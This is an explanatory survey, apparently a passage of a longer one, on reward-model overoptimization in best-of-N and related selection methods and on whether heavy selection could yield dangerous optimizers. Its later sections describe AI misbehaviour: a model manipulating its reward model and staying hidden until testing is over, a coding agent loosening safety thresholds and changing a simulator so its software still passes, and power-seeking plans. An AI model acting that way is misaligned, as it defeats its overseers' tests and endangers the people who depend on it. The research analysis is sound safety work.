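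1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the batch is 1.
3. Use max(0, (score − λ)/β) as the weight of each output. Outputs below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.
4. Go through a second batch of N outputs in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If the program accepts none, it returns one more, unselected output.

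To illustrate the effect, we can suppose that the base policy can write only the four answers about the sky, each equally likely. With β = 1, the cutoff is −0.27, and the program returns the polished wrong answer 54% of the time, the good plain answer 34% and the vague one 12%. Average true quality is 4.6, compared with 4 for a random answer and 2 for always taking the highest-scoring one. The program always returns the polished wrong answer when β is 0.2 or less, and chooses almost at random when β is very large.

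An output's weight is the factor by which its probability rises, and it can't exceed R/β + 1 however large N is. Once N is a few times R/β or more, a larger N mainly makes the cutoff more accurate and a failure to accept anything less likely. The loss is then at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β,

and N no longer appears. A small β exposes the program to the reward model's errors, and a large one wastes what the reward model gets right. The best choice, β = ε/√C, makes all three terms equal, so the loss matches the limit for any method up to a constant. With the numbers in the table, and the constant again set to 1, the total is 0.09 instead of 0.31, and it takes a few thousand draws.

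The guarantee sets a minimum quality. Huang and colleagues note that if the method starts out above that minimum, its results can still decline towards it as N grows. The best β also depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. But even a developer who knew both could not get the same guarantee from best-of-N selection.

### What happened at 8,192 draws

Huang and colleagues tested the method with several small language models and four reward models. For each problem, they drew 20,000 answers and resampled from that pool. The table shows the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, relative to a single unselected answer.

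| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% ± 1.1 | +0.9% ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% ± 1.1 | +5.6% ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% ± 1.0 | +12.0% ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% ± 1.0 | +12.4% ± 0.9 |

With the weakest reward model, the new method prevented the damage, but its 0.9% gain was within the margin of error. With the strongest, best-of-N selection did slightly better, also within the margin of error. On harder mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, the new method had the higher average in six of eight comparisons, but the margins of error overlapped in all eight.

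The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found for each task but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N selection. A developer who could tune β could tune N instead, and accuracy with the weakest reward model had peaked at a much smaller N.

They suspect that the differences were small because answers were graded only as right or wrong. With such grading, the ideal target returns correct answers in their original proportions, and a well-chosen N is already nearly optimal. They expect a larger advantage under finer measures, such as checking that each proof is valid as well as that its final answer is right, but leave that test to future work.

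### The case for ordinary best-of-N selection

Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, has since co-written a partial rebuttal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* notes that in the 2025 experiments, Best-of-N with a well-tuned N mostly either gave better answers than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples. It argues that the theory had measured the wrong things.

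One of them is the reward model's error. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which output wins. The rebuttal replaces ε² with δ, the share of random pairs that the proxy and the true reward order differently (a tie in only one of them counts as half). It also replaces expected true reward with win rate. The loss in win rate is then at most a constant times

N × δ × log(1/δ) + a coverage term that shrinks as N grows.

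No method that works by drawing and scoring outputs can guarantee much less, so best-of-N selection with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The conclusion changes because win rate ignores how much better the winner is. Suppose every output from two policies is worth 1, except that 1% of the first policy's outputs are worth 100. The first policy has almost twice the expected reward, but its win rate against any opponent can be at most one percentage point higher. A small δ therefore does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward. The cases where best-of-N selection does badly in the 2025 theory depend on rare outputs of this kind. Both results are correct, and a developer has to decide whether such outputs matter.

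Best-of-N selection still declines under this measure when N is too large, since the first term grows with N. The rebuttal removes the decline with a simple change:

1. Choose a number M.
2. Draw N outputs and keep the N/M with the highest scores, rounding up.
3. Return one of these at random.

This method works like a quantilizer, an older proposal for limiting optimization. As N grows, it approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the base policy's outputs, so it never makes any output much more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy. In the bound on the loss, M replaces N, apart from an extra term of 1/N that shrinks toward zero as N grows.

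This can work well in the earlier example of a rare flaw, where one output in 1,000 gets the highest proxy reward but has a true reward of −3. If M is 100 and N is 10,000, the program keeps 100 outputs, of which about 10 are flawed, so it returns a flawed one about 10% of the time. Ordinary best-of-N selection with the same N would return one almost every time.

| N or M | True reward, best-of-N | True reward, random draw from the top 1/M (N very large) |
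|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.71 |
| 50 | 1.99 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.13 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | −0.71 | −3.00 |

With a suitable M, the modified method does better than best-of-N selection does at its peak, and its performance stays at that level however many outputs the program draws. In the last row, M is so large that the top thousandth consists entirely of flawed outputs, so the program always returns one. Best-of-1,000 does better only because 37% of its batches happen to contain no flawed output.

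The paper reports no experiments. It predicts that ordinary best-of-N selection will remain the dominant method wherever developers don't need protection against a large N, because M needs tuning too.

### Choosing softly among the samples

Soft best-of-N selection picks one of the N samples with probability proportional to e^(t × score). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that as N grows with t fixed, the result approaches exponential tilting of strength t. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted and soft policies, averaged over the tilted policy's outputs, is at most sinh²(t/2)/N nats, where sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. With 1,000 samples, the bound is 0.04 nats for t = 5 but 5.5 nats for t = 10, so strong tilts need far more samples.

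A fixed t also limits the total optimization pressure. Aminian and colleagues show that for scores between 0 and R, the KL divergence from the base policy is at most

log( N / (1 + (N − 1) × e^(−tR)) ),

which never exceeds tR. With tR = 3, even a billion draws apply no more than 3 nats. Their analysis gives a simple rule about when this helps. If the proxy is exact, smoothing only sacrifices reward, and ordinary best-of-N selection is better. If the proxy has errors, some intermediate t can give a better guarantee.

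The test used a 1-billion-parameter language model and prompts designed to expose safety problems, with another language model as the measure of true quality. When the reward model was weak, quality declined at large N under ordinary selection, and smoothing reduced the decline.

Selection can still favor the wrong outputs when the divergence is limited. In the rare-flaw example, a flawed output scores 10 while normal ones almost never exceed 4, and the exponential magnifies this gap. At t = 0.7 and very large N, 46% of returned outputs are flawed. The best t gives an expected true reward of only 0.25. The straight-line weights of InferenceTimePessimism raise this to 1.43 at the best β, but a random draw from the top 2% gives 2.17 because how extreme the flawed scores are doesn't affect it. If a developer tunes N and t together, soft selection can always match ordinary best-of-N selection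 with a very large t, but N is then no longer safe to increase.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, combine the exponential and straight-line weights and let the scores for each prompt determine the mixture. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and weight each output by

(1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ sets the strength and α lies between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they rise in a straight line. With λ = 0.1, an output with the maximum score gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a score of zero under exponential weights, 36 times at α = 1.5, and 11 times at α = 2.

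To set α, the program estimates how tightly roughly the √N highest scores cluster near the maximum. If many outputs score close to the maximum, α moves towards 2 and selection becomes more cautious. If very high scores are rare, α moves towards 1 so that selection can pick out the few best outputs. Hsu and colleagues call the clustered case "heavy-tailed", whereas earlier a heavy tail meant that scores far above the rest were fairly common.

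They compared the methods with three language models and four reward models, for N up to 1,024, on the kinds of problem Huang and colleagues used. As N grew, accuracy tended to rise and then fall under ordinary and soft selection, while under the straight-line weights it tended to stop improving early. With the adaptive method, accuracy peaked higher than with the straight-line weights and didn't later fall. The pattern was similar on a set of general instructions, with a larger reward model as the true reward.

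The theory behind the method is less convincing than these results. Two reward models can produce identical score distributions even if one gives its highest scores to the best outputs and the other gives them to flawed ones, so the shape of the distribution can't be used to tell whether the highest scores are right. Hsu and colleagues assume a fixed average error and work out the safest weights under that assumption. They acknowledge that the estimate is noisy below about 50 draws, that their formula for α is a heuristic, and that it can be wrong when the distribution has several peaks.

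### Asking several reward models

Other researchers keep the selection rule and try to correct the score. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different random starting point for its final layer and a different order of training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Here is an invented case with three reward models, again using the sky answers. The variance rule subtracts half the variance.

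| Answer | Three scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plain and correct | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B. Polished and wrong | 1.9, 1.8, −0.5 | 1.07 | −0.5 | 0.45 |

The average still favors the wrong answer, because two inflated scores outweigh the third. The other two rules choose the right one.

Coste and colleagues' results followed this pattern. With 44-million-parameter reward models and 12,500 draws, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% when the training labels were clean and up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. With the noisy labels, the gold score still declined at large N under the average, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. These gains added to those from larger reward models and more data. Even with 1.3-billion-parameter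 reward models, almost as large as the language model, the minimum and the variance penalty gave a worthwhile improvement.

These methods detect disagreement, so they can't correct an error that every member makes. If all three reward models in the table had given the polished answer a score of about 1.9, every rule would have chosen it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that such errors remain and that ensembles reduce overoptimization without eliminating it. Shared errors seem especially likely in Coste and colleagues' design, because all five members started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels. If those labels consistently favored long answers, retraining with a new random seed would not remove that bias.

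Taking the minimum score across an ensemble can also reject good outputs, because a single reward model that underrates an output is enough to rule it out. Larger ensembles are more likely to include such a model.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about outputs unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity with a second network and subtract it from the score. Their method has three steps:

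1. Run typical outputs of the language model through the first few layers of the reward model, and record the internal values those layers produce.
2. Train a small network to predict these values from the text. This needs prompts and outputs but no labels.
3. During selection, measure the network's prediction error for each candidate and subtract a multiple of it from the proxy reward.

The network predicts well for text like its training examples and badly for unusual text. Reinforcement learning researchers had used such errors for the opposite purpose, in a method called "curiosity" that rewards an agent for exploring situations it has not seen before.

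Yu and colleagues trained the network on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to GSM8K problems. They then tested it on other GSM8K problems, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
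| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly eliminated the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty, but it fell to 1.7% without it.

On the two unfamiliar tasks, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the most typical answer. Even on GSM8K, typicality alone did almost as well as the combination, so the reward model contributed little. It was the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST model, which also did worst in Huang and colleagues' tests. These results don't show how much the penalty would help a good reward model, and the penalty might do harm by rejecting unusual but correct answers.

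Some of the gain may also come from format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, while the penalized score was higher for a short, correct answer that did. Such a network can easily detect an unfamiliar format, but a fluent mistake in a familiar format may be harder to detect.

Two of the paper's comparisons help explain why the method works. Replacing the reward model's internal values with those of a random network lowered the best accuracy at N = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9%, so the detector has to measure familiarity in terms of features the reward model uses. Larger networks predicted the values more accurately but selected worse answers, probably because they also predicted them well for unusual text and so failed to flag it.

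### Tuning N with true rewards

The most direct remedy is to find the peak and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune, which starts from a set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to ranks u between 0 and 1 and looks for the N that satisfies

∫ Q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0,

where Q(u) is the average true reward at rank u. The left-hand side is the slope of expected true reward as N changes, so it is zero at a peak. Similar equations give the best temperature for soft selection.

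The true rewards can come from people, or from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every output. The developer needs them only once, as long as the prompts, the language model and the reward model stay much the same. HedgeTune relies on the curve having a single turning point, which the theory doesn't guarantee. If the curve turns more than once, the algorithm could stop at a low point or a peak that isn't the highest. Plotting the whole curve with the subset method described earlier uses the same data and avoids this risk.

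Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single post and set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring outputs, where it fell as the proxy rose. When it fell only in the top 5%, soft selection with the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary selection from about N = 50 onwards. They also tested soft selection on Coste and colleagues' outputs, with reward models trained on partly wrong labels. Tuning soft selection reached the peak true reward when there was one, but the best setting was no selection when the proxy was misleading from the start.

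The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which sets N by drawing a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adding one. Because μ can be any positive number, a developer can apply less pressure than best-of-2, or an amount between best-of-2 and best-of-3. If proxy rewards are evenly spread, as ranks are, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum needed for the same expected proxy reward. However, true reward still falls when μ is too large.

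A tuned N is also a compromise across prompts. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the answer selected for the riddle changed from right to wrong between 10 and 30 draws, while answers to another prompt might keep improving up to 1,000. Huang and colleagues consider this a serious problem because a developer may be unable to tell what N is safe for each prompt.

### What each remedy needs and costs

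| Remedy | What the developer needs in advance | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning N | True rewards for a sample of outputs | Good outputs that appear only in larger batches |
| InferenceTimePessimism | The range of scores, and a suitable β | Reward, when the proxy is accurate |
| Random draw from the top 1/M | A suitable M | The ability to choose within the top 1/M |
| Soft best-of-N | A suitable temperature | Reward, when the proxy is accurate |
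| Best-of-Tails | The range of scores, a temperature and a typical tail estimate | Reliability with fewer than about 50 draws |
| Several reward models | Several training runs | More computation per output, and good outputs that one member underrates |
| Penalty for unfamiliar outputs | Typical outputs and a penalty strength | Good outputs that are unusual |

Four of the remedies limit optimization through a setting other than N. They make extra draws safe, but the new setting limits the quality of the output, and finding a good setting usually takes some true rewards. A developer who has those can use them to tune N instead, without further resources.

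Ensembles and the penalty for unfamiliar outputs differ because they add information about where the reward model may be wrong, so they can raise peak performance as well as prevent the decline after it, as the penalty did on GSM8K. They are also less sensitive to their settings. Coste and colleagues found that many values of the variance penalty worked well, and Yu and colleagues found that results on GSM8K changed little across a fairly wide range of penalty strengths. Neither method has a guarantee for large N like the one for InferenceTimePessimism, and the decline on BigBench-Hard shows that a penalty can be too weak once the reward model's errors are large enough.

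## Can a large N make a weak model a strong optimizer?

The declines described so far mostly produce worse answers, such as a wrong sum or a padded summary. Some researchers worry about a more serious failure, that heavy selection could turn a weak and apparently harmless model into a system that finds dangerous plans. The likelihood of this depends mainly on how often the model would write such plans without selection.

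### No kind of output becomes more than N times as likely

A single draw from the base policy has some probability p of being a given kind of output, such as code with a hidden back door.

1. Selection returns one of the N draws, so it can return such an output only if the batch contains at least one.
2. The probability that the batch contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.
3. This is never more than N × p, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances.

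The proof doesn't mention the score, so the limit holds for a perfect reward model, a broken one, or one that someone designed to pick the worst output. *BOND* (2024), which trains models to imitate best-of-N selection, gives the exact probability of returning a particular output y:

p(y) × B^(N−1) × (1 + A/B + (A/B)² + … + (A/B)^(N−1)).

Here A is the probability that a draw scores lower than y, and B is the probability that it scores no higher. The sum has N terms, and B and A/B are both at most 1, so the factor multiplying p(y) is at most N.

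The table shows how often selection returns a given kind of output in the worst case, when the reward model ranks that kind above everything else.

| Base probability | N = 16 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 16 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 16 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

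An output with a base probability of 10^(−12) therefore has less than a 10^(−6) chance of being selected, even with a million draws. This limit also applies to good outputs. If a weak model writes a correct proof once in a trillion attempts, a million draws will almost certainly not produce one, however good the verifier is.

### Quantilizers

An older proposal for safer AI relies on the same kind of limit. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested "quantilizers" as a replacement for agents that pick the best available action. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

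A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. If actions can also do harm that the utility function leaves out, such as crashing a market while trying to make money on it, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of acting at random from the trusted distribution. For a quantilizer that uses the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. By the same argument, the expected harm from best-of-100 selection is at most 100 times that of an unselected output.

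MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. For normally distributed scores, a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and best-of-100 averages 2.51.

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, but strong optimization might select the rotten one. The guarantee is useful only if rotten apples are rare. If a tenth of the heap is rotten, 100 times the original risk is more than 100%, so the limit rules nothing out. A language model trained to imitate people is plausibly a trusted distribution for many tasks, but further training on rewards can make it less trustworthy.

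Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions in the trusted distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The weakness in repeated games matters a great deal for AI agents, which make many choices in a row.

### Choosing again at every step

A developer who draws 1,600 complete attempts at a task and keeps the best applies 9.2 bits of optimization. If the task has 100 steps, the developer could instead use the blockwise method described earlier and choose among 16 candidates at each step. This can apply up to 265 bits. It also takes 1,600 samples, but each is only one step long, so the model generates only as much text as in 16 complete attempts.

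The limit on how much selection can raise an output's probability rises even more. Each choice can make a step up to 16 times as likely, so 100 choices can make a particular sequence of steps up to 16^100, or about 10^120, times as likely. Beirami and colleagues say that selecting block by block effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete outputs.

If a model takes each step of a 40-step harmful plan half the time, it completes the whole plan about once in a trillion attempts. If the reward model favors the harmful option at every step, choosing among 16 candidates at each step completes the plan 99.9% of the time, using 640 short samples. Choosing among a million complete attempts would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the completed plan.

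Stepwise selection doesn't help if a single step makes the whole plan improbable. When 39 steps are routine and the fortieth has a probability of one in a trillion whatever came before, choosing among 16 candidates raises that probability to at most 16 in a trillion. The danger comes from plans whose steps each look ordinary. Stepwise selection also requires the reward model to score the right steps highly before the outcome is visible, which is harder than scoring a finished result.

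*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* explains another reason that selection among complete outputs is weak. When a score adds up over many parts, good and bad parts tend to cancel out, so most long outputs have similar average scores per part. Suppose an output has 100 parts with independent, normally distributed scores, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 complete outputs has an expected total of 17.7, while choosing the best of 16 options for each part gives an expected total of 177. Selecting among complete outputs would require roughly 10^69 of them to reach an expected total of 177.

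Developers already use stepwise selection. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) reports that stepwise selection reaches rewards similar to those of ordinary best-of-N with far fewer candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that balances several objectives and selects after every 16 tokens.

| Candidates per block | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) | Reward on the worst objective |
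|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 |

A single choice among complete answers would need about three trillion draws to reach 27.7 nats. The actual divergence may be much lower than these bounds, so the table shows only the maximum optimization the method could have applied.

Repeated training has a similar effect. If a model learned to reproduce its best-of-16 outputs exactly, selecting the best of 16 from the new model would be equivalent to selecting the best of 256 from the original. Ten such rounds would be equivalent to selecting the best of about a trillion. Real training is less exact, but no fixed N limits the result of many rounds. An output that never appears in the training samples can become more likely only if the model generalizes from related ones.

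### The case for concern

Raemon's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who argues that the danger lies in the search for effective plans. His example is a list of every possible plan to cure cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult goal. Most ways of acquiring power conflict with human values, which are complex and take many bits to specify. The danger is therefore present even if the AI only writes plans and never acts.

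Raemon considers the obvious answer of reading the plans and rejecting the bad ones, but people may be unable to tell which plans are harmful and may have to read a great many before finding a good one. Wentworth adds that nearly all possible plans either fail or do harm, whereas people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

Best-of-N selection resembles this search in that it ranks plans and returns the top one, but it draws the plans from the base policy rather than from all possible plans. Its chance of returning a harmful plan therefore depends on how often the model writes one that the reward model scores above every ordinary plan. If that happens once in 10,000 draws, best-of-16 returns such a plan 0.16% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. Wentworth's argument gives a reason to expect harmful plans to rank highly on difficult tasks,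 but it doesn't show that a language model writes them often.

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story in which a user asks a language model with no goals or memory for a better way to get paperclips quickly. The model replies with a short program that prompts it for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. In one version of the story, the user runs the program, which grows into a self-improving system. Veedrac argues that the model proposes this program because it is an effective answer, and that no hidden motive is necessary.

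Although the story isn't evidence, it illustrates a gap in the argument for quantilizers. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its task to a more dangerous optimizer as long as such delegation is rare in the trusted distribution. But current coding models ordinarily write programs that call another language model, so limiting the probability of such a program to N times its original value gives little protection.

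A capable model might also learn to manipulate the reward model. *Embedded Agency* expects this adversarial form of Goodhart's law to appear only at higher levels of optimization than the other forms. It may also stay hidden during testing, since an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their fitted curves might not hold for more capable models because of such manipulation. They thought it might come with sudden changes that earlier trends wouldn't predict.

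The warning applies to best-of-N selection even though the base policy has no access to the scores. If 1% of a model's answers are manipulative and the reward model always scores those highest, best-of-100 returns a manipulative answer 63% of the time. A curve fitted to an earlier model that never wrote such answers would not reveal the problem.

Cheaper sampling can increase optimization pressure much more when a developer selects at every step than when they select once among complete outputs. If the price falls tenfold, a developer can draw ten times as many complete outputs for the same money, which adds about 2.3 nats. With 100 successive choices, going from 16 candidates to 160 at each step raises the upper bound on the total by about 225 nats.

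Some of the strongest warnings concern training rather than selection. In Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the main threat is reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes on long, real-world tasks. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would select for misaligned agents, and had put the chance of a catastrophic result at 20% to 25%. That estimate is weak evidence about best-of-N selection from a fixed model, which doesn't change the model's weights. It does matter for the choice of base policy, because a misaligned model would produce a much higher share of harmful outputs to select from.

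### The case against

Best-of-N selection is a weak optimizer, which is why OpenAI recommends it only for small amounts of optimization. It also can't add abilities the model lacks, so its results depend on coverage, as in the analysis by Huang and colleagues.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives a more general reason for reassurance. A direct optimizer, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves, works out the best response to each new situation. With enough computation, its behavior can differ arbitrarily from what it did before. An amortized optimizer, such as a neural network trained on past solutions, maps a situation straight to an answer and tends to stay close to its training data. Millidge thinks amortized systems are likely to be much safer, partly because their abilities are less likely to jump suddenly.

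Best-of-N selection combines amortized and direct optimization. The language model is amortized and proposes the candidates, and choosing among them directly optimizes the score. A single round of selection can only return a candidate the model proposed. Selecting at each step is closer to the search in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Millidge cites as a hybrid, where a trained network suggests moves and a search explores their consequences. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid too, though mostly amortized, so the reassurance is only partial.

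Millidge also argues that a model trained to imitate existing text can't produce a correct textbook from the year 2100, because no such book is in the data. More training would only make it better at writing what people today would guess the book contains. This argument is weaker for current models, which are also trained with reinforcement learning and so do more than imitate.

Richard Ngo, whose debate with Yudkowsky prompted the conversation, challenged Wentworth's argument itself by asking what happens if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster" or "solve the Riemann hypothesis". The argument's structure stays the same, but it is clearly wrong about chess, and Ngo guessed that it was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis too. Some difficult tasks evidently don't require a power-seeking plan.

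Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo accepted this but asked why the line should be drawn at any particular difficulty. Others objected that an unlimited optimizer would be dangerous even at chess, since it might drug its opponent or seize computers to check its moves. Ngo answered that everyone agrees unlimited optimizers are dangerous, and that the useful question is which tasks some AI that people can build could do safely.

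The main disagreement about best-of-N selection is how much larger N must be to produce harmful, higher-scoring plans than to produce ordinary good ones. If good plans become available at N = 100 and the harmful ones appear only after a billion draws, selection is useful and safe over a wide range of N. If the harmful ones appear at N = 1,000, that range is very narrow. Neither side has measured these numbers for difficult real-world tasks.

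### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which strong optimization leads to bad outcomes. In its model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

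Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. In the first, the agent acts without knowing anything about its environment or the designer's goals. For example, a robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a highly capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to the designer's goals, and may rearrange the world in ways that leave little of value. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold s between these baselines.

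Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) × [ s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂( (1 − s)/(1 − b) ) ] bits.

Here b is slightly above the second baseline. The number a measures how easily a capable agent can bring about a chosen outcome. It is the agent's chance of success, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where that chance is highest.

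A simplified version of their example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which is attainable in the environment. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in most groups. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so even the 300,000 comparisons in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues would be too few.

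Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. A designer can correct any one such failure after noticing it, but can't list all of them in advance.

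They estimate that describing one outcome for this agent, a full record of future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This probably exaggerates the problem. Their own formula depends on the information needed to identify some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If 1% of outcomes are safe, identifying one takes about 6.6 bits, however long its full description is. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost inconceivably rare.

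The first theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. But reward models generalize from examples, and they usually start from language models already trained on a great deal of text about what people value.

A second theorem allows some generalization by grouping outcomes into clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that a now measures how easily the agent can reach a cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If either all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable or none are, a doesn't change.

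The result depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose instead that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others, and that a cluster contains ten million outcomes. Then at least one of them is attainable 99.995% of the time. The multiplier 1/a falls from a million to about 1, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Real environments are presumably somewhere between these extremes, so the theorem shows one way strong optimization can fail, but not that it usually will.

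### Why some pressure can still help

Their third result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. The agent starts from the best policies available without any information, and it maximizes

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from that starting point.

The solution is an exponential tilt of strength λ, the kind of policy that best-of-N selection approximates. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give a better expected result than no optimization, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

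If the proxy is even slightly correlated with true reward among the starting policies, a small tilt toward the proxy raises average true reward, for the same reason that a second draw is worthwhile. The result guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. It doesn't show that a particular reward model will help, how large the gain will be, or how much pressure is too much.

Researchers disagree about whether limiting optimization is a practical safety measure. Marklund and colleagues recommend it, either by keeping a policy close to its starting point or by stopping training early, but acknowledge that it also limits how useful the system can be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers this loss of usefulness too great to justify the approach. It traces the approach to Taylor's intuition that exploiting a flawed reward takes more optimization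 than doing the task properly, but argues that weaker optimization would probably restrict the agent's planning everywhere.

Both papers suggest alternatives. Marklund and colleagues favor updating the proxy while the agent works, for instance by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Google DeepMind's paper describes limiting the planning horizon, so that training never rewards a step for its long-term consequences. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this prevented language-model agents from exploiting rewards through multi-step plans. Those experiments concerned training, but the idea addresses the main weakness of stepwise selection, which is that a series of ordinary-looking steps can lead to a very unusual result.

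### Does a realistic N reach the dangerous range?

A large N almost certainly can't make a weak model a strong optimizer when selection is a single choice among complete outputs. The catastrophe Marklund and colleagues describe requires skill, and they point out that an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 tokens and the model picks each necessary token with a probability of one in ten, each sample has a 10^(−1,000) chance of containing the plan, so no feasible N would make the plan likely to appear. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem also assumes an agent that finds the best possible policy, which takes far more optimization than picking the best of 64 or even 60,000 samples.

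A strong model differs from a weak one because it already has the skill. Suppose a service answers a billion requests, and its model writes a seriously harmful answer once in a million attempts. Without selection, it gives about 1,000 harmful answers. If the reward model prefers them, best-of-16 could raise this to 16,000. If the base rate were one in a trillion, the expected number under best-of-16 would be at most 0.016. Reducing the base rate by a factor of a million improves safety far more than any plausible reduction in N.

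The least certain case is a capable agent that selects among candidates at every step of a long task. Choosing among 16 candidates a hundred times can apply up to 183 nats of optimization pressure, but Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-N curve only up to about 10 nats. No experiment described here has tested how true quality changes over the rest of that range. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a model with fixed weights is safe, since it doesn't explicitly optimize an objective once deployed. Selecting among its outputs at every step gives such a model an explicit objective.
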